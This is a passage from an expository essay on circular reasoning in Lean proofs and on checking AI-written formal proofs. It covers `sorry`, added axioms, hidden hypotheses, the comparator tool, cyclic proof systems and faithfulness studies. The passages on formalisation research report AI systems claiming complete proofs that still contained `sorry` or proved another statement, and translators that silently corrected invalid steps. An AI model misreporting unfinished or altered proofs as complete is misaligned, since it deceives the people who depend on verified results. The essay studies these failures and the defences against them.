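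Termination matters because a proof in Lean is a kind of value, and a theorem with arguments is a function that returns such values. A function that calls itself forever never has to produce the proof it is supposed to return. In a blog post on recursive definitions, Lean's developers give the example of a function that tries one whole number after another until it finds one with a given property. If no such number exists, the function never stops, so it could be declared to return anything, including a proof that 1 = 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* warns that unrestricted recursion would allow proofs of the form "proposition P is true because proposition P is true".

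Proof by induction passes the test because the proof for n + 1 cites the theorem only for n. In less obvious cases, the writer names a quantity that gets smaller with every citation. The blog post gives the example of a search that runs from `start` up to a limit `to`. The proof of a fact about this search cites the theorem being proved, which the developers call "seemingly circular reasoning". Lean accepts the proof because the named quantity, `to - start`, gets smaller each time.

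Lean also rejects circular imports between files. The Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules* explains that Lean processes imported files before the file that imports them, so two files that import each other could never be processed. *Imports and Dependencies* recommends moving the shared material into a third file. Lean's build tool reports circular imports as a "build cycle", but Buzzard (2023), in *build cycle detected*, got the same message because a file's name began with a numeral.

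### Assuming the conclusion in valid Lean code

None of these rules prevents a writer from begging the question. Lean accepts all of the following:

```lean
-- as a hypothesis
theorem rootA (h : Irrational (√2 + 1)) : Irrational √2 := dropOne h

-- as an axiom
axiom plusOneB : Irrational (√2 + 1)
theorem rootB : Irrational √2 := dropOne plusOneB

-- as a placeholder
theorem plusOneC : Irrational (√2 + 1) := sorry
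theorem rootC : Irrational √2 := dropOne plusOneC
```

In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean warns at that line but lets later proofs use the result. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows its double check mark beside a theorem even if the theorem depends on a result that uses `sorry`. So `rootC` looks finished to someone who reads only that theorem. Axioms don't cause a warning at all. The same reference's *Axioms* says that an axiom must be a well-formed statement but faces "no further requirements".

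Added axioms and placeholders are both easy to find because Lean tracks the axioms behind every proof. The command `#print axioms rootB` lists `plusOneB`, and `#print axioms rootC` lists `sorryAx`, Lean's axiom for placeholders. An ordinary proof should depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones named in Lean's manual.

The same command reports no problem with `rootA`, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem and `rootA` is a valid proof that if √2 + 1 is irrational, then √2 is irrational. But the problem requires a theorem without the "if". Someone has to compare the theorem's statement with the problem to catch the difference.

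This can be difficult when the extra hypothesis looks like ordinary set-up. In the earlier example of the sequence that starts with √2, the student assumed that a limit L exists and showed that L = 2. A formal version could take as a hypothesis that the sequence converges to a number L, and conclude that L = 2. Lean would accept the student's argument as a proof of that statement. But the problem was to prove that the sequence converges, and the formal version assumes it. Writers can also hide an assumption inside a definition, so a reader has to check the definitions too.

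Published benchmarks contain such mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews a widely used set of competition problems in Lean and finds formal statements that are easier to prove than the originals, some because the person who formalised them added "helpful assumptions".

The best protection is to lock the theorem statement before anyone writes the proof. With Lean's comparator tool, a person writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, and the model submits its proof separately. Comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, including all the definitions behind them, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It would reject `rootA` because of the extra hypothesis, `rootB` because of the axiom and `rootC` because of the placeholder. Lean's manual recommends comparator for unreviewed AI proofs, which it puts in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. *LLM2Cert*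 (2026) describes a similar safeguard that locks the theorem and audits the axioms. *MathlibLemma* (2026) instead searches the text of each model-written proof for placeholders and new axioms. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports such failures in early experiments with automatic formalisation, where systems claimed to have complete proofs that still contained `sorry` or proved something other than the target.

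The checker can also contain bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records one, fixed on 28 July 2026, that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted, even when comparator was used. A proof that is circular by mistake is very unlikely to exploit such a bug. A more common risk is a mistaken statement in the trusted file, which comparator can't detect.

### When a model writes the statement

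In many systems, no person writes the trusted statement. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, classifies methods of checking language models by the source of the standard they check against and by what a pass guarantees. The scale runs from L0, where an output has no support beyond the model that produced it, to L5, a universal guarantee that Yin argues is impossible. Safe, one of the systems Yin surveys, turns each step of a solution into a Lean theorem and tries to prove it. Yin puts Lean's check of the proofs at L4 but the theorem statements at L0, because a language model writes them and nothing checks them.

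For circular derivations, this matters even if the model translates every step faithfully. The two lines about √2 become two theorems:

```lean
theorem step1 (h : Irrational (√2 + 1)) : Irrational √2 := dropOne h
theorem step2 (h : Irrational √2) : Irrational (√2 + 1) := addOne h
```

Lean verifies both `step1` and `step2`, so a system that counts verified steps would give the derivation the maximum score. Lean is a more reliable checker, but checking step by step still misses the circularity for the same reason as before. To expose it, the system must also require a proof that √2 is irrational, with no hypotheses and using only `step1` and `step2`, because no such proof exists.

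In a related failure, Yin's own system proposed a = 2 as the answer to a problem whose solutions are 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem's condition confirmed the answer, because the check never received the missing 0. The earlier solution that begins "Let x = 3" makes the same mistake when the equation is x² = 9. Yin's argument is mainly conceptual, and the experiments don't show that verification improves accuracy. On 20 mathematics problems, the full system solved between 13 and 16 in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The point about statements doesn't depend on those results, because it follows from how systems like Safe work.

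### Placeholders and missing arrows

In *From Sorry to QED*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use placeholders deliberately. Their system, MathEye, has a language model draft a Lean proof and replaces each part that fails with `sorry`, so that Lean can check the rest. MathEye then draws a dependency graph and picks a small set of unproved claims that would complete the proof. A mathematics student answers yes or no to each claim, and those the student confirms enter the proof as "certified assumptions".

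In one MathEye example, the lemma is that if a ≤ b, then c + a ≤ c + b. When its proof is complete, the graph has arrows from the premises to the lemma. Replacing the proof with the placeholder `sorry` removes those arrows, because `sorry` doesn't cite anything. MathEye uses the missing arrows to detect that the lemma still needs support.

Replacing a failed proof with `sorry` is sensible for an ordinary gap, but it would hide the evidence of a circle. Suppose the model tries to prove the lemma `rootPlusOne` from the main theorem `root`. Lean rejects the citation, and MathEye replaces the proof with `sorry`, which removes the arrow from `root` to `rootPlusOne` in the graph. The graph now shows an unsupported lemma, with no sign that the model tried to derive it from the conclusion. If MathEye prompts a student to say whether √2 + 1 is irrational, the student will correctly answer yes. The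 final proof then assumes a claim that needs the same proof as the conclusion.

MathEye has some protection against this. A language model rates the difficulty of each claim from 0 for a given to 1 for the theorem itself, and MathEye prefers claims with low ratings when it chooses its questions. A claim equivalent to the theorem should get a high rating, but only if the model recognises the equivalence.

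Circular support can also satisfy the rules for choosing claims, because they test each statement locally. A statement counts as proved only if a person confirms it or a step derives it from statements that count as proved. If `root` and `rootPlusOne` are each other's only support, the program can count both as proved without breaking this rule, even though nobody has confirmed either. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that their rules are exact when the graph has no cycles, as is the case when results depend only on earlier ones. MathEye also adds arrows by matching mathematical patterns, so it would have to ensure that these don't create a cycle.

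With this help, MathEye completed 28 of 30 graduate-level problems, while five automated systems together completed nine. It needed a median of five answers per problem. Lean checked that each theorem follows from the confirmed claims, but the claims depend on a student's judgement.

### Why a formal proof doesn't vindicate the prose

Someone who suspects that a model's prose proof is circular might have it translated into Lean. If the translation states the right theorem, uses no unusual axioms, and is accepted by Lean, the theorem is true. But the prose may still be circular, because the translator may have supplied the missing argument.

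The missing argument may come from the library, as in the earlier triangle proof. Mathlib contains a proof that √2 is irrational, so an automated prover can prove the first line of the √2 example by applying `addOne` to that theorem.

Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so it accepts a formal proof that takes a different route from the written one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and derives a contradiction. One Lean proof instead compares the triangle with its mirror image. That proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether Euclid's argument works. A translation that keeps the general outline can still lose steps. Cabral and colleagues found that one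 automated Lean command had replaced three steps of a written proof.

Mao and colleagues built a system that keeps much closer to the text. It matches each sentence with a formal step, keeps the steps in order and requires any proposition that a sentence cites to appear before that step. It found at least 52 gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, including two wrong citations in the translation. It would probably reveal more about a circular proof than a system that looks for any proof of the theorem. But Mao and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness is impossible, because a formal proof has to add steps that prose leaves out and Lean requires. When a circular derivation rests on a true premise, adding the missing proof of that premise also removes the circularity. A person would have to check whether the system had added a routine detail or the whole argument.

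*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured a related kind of repair. It altered valid steps from ProcessBench solutions to make them invalid, then had eight models translate both versions into Lean. If Lean can prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator has probably corrected the error without saying so, which the paper calls "silent correction". All four models trained specifically for translation did this often, and those that were better at translating valid steps did it more. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. In one case, a translator changed x from a real number to a whole number in a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5. No whole number satisfies that equation, so any conclusion follows from the assumption, and the invalid step became provable.

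*LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One cause was a loop that revised each translation until Lean could process it, and sometimes corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve the meaning. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way. *FaithSieve* (2026) concludes that a successful Lean proof isn't enough evidence unless its statement matches the original claim.

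These figures don't show how often translators repair circular derivations. Cornish and colleagues' test looks for false steps that become provable, so it can't detect such repairs, because the premises of a circular derivation are usually true. A better test would be to give translators circular proofs of true theorems and count how often their translations pass Lean.

Whether a proof is circular can also depend on its definitions. Mathlib defines sine through the exponential series, so a Lean version of the earlier proof by L'Hôpital's rule is sound. The same proof may still be circular in a course that defines sine with triangles and circles.

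### Proof systems that allow cycles

Some formal systems, called cyclic proof systems, allow a proof to return to its own goal. James Brotherston and Alex Simpson developed well-known ones for reasoning about inductively defined things such as the whole numbers. In a small example, written here in prose, the goal is to show that every whole number n, starting from 0, is even or odd.

> If n = 0, then n is even.
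> Otherwise n = m + 1 for some whole number m. By the claim we are proving, m is even or odd.
> If m is even, n is odd. If m is odd, n is even.

The second line cites the goal, but for a smaller number. If the claim were false for some n, it would also be false for n − 1, then for n − 2, and so on forever. That is impossible, because whole numbers can't keep getting smaller. This is proof by induction in another form.

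A cyclic proof can contain several loops, so a reader can follow infinitely many routes through it. Brotherston and Simpson's condition requires every infinite route to have some quantity that never grows along the route and that shrinks infinitely often. A false claim would then lead to an endless descent, as in the example.

Checking that something shrinks at every step is not enough. Consider this "proof" that no two whole numbers x and y add up to 5:

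> If x > 0, the claim for x and y follows from the claim for x − 1 and y + 1, which have the same sum.
> If x = 0 and y > 0, the claim follows from the claim for 1 and y − 1, which also have the same sum.
> If x and y are both 0, their sum is 0, which is not 5.

The claim is false, since 2 + 3 = 5, even though every inference is valid and each of the first two lines makes one of the numbers smaller. The case of 0 and 5 relies on the case of 1 and 4, which relies on the case of 0 and 5 again. Around this loop, x and y each alternately rise and fall, so neither keeps decreasing without rising again, and the condition fails. No single line causes the failure, and the first would be harmless in a proof that dealt with x = 0 directly, because x could then shrink only finitely many times.

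Conversely, a step can make no progress and still be acceptable. An example from Lean's developers splits a search function into two parts that call each other. `search` tests a number and passes the same numbers to `searchAbove`, which adds 1 to `start` and calls `search` again. The call to `searchAbove` leaves `to - start` unchanged, but every complete trip around the loop reduces it. Lean accepts the pair once the programmer supplies a measure that falls at both calls. The first part of this measure is `to - start`. The second part, which matters only when the first stays the same, is 1 for `search` and 0 for `searchAbove`. Lean can then check each call separately, but finding a suitable measure still requires looking at the whole loop, and none exists for the proof about 5.
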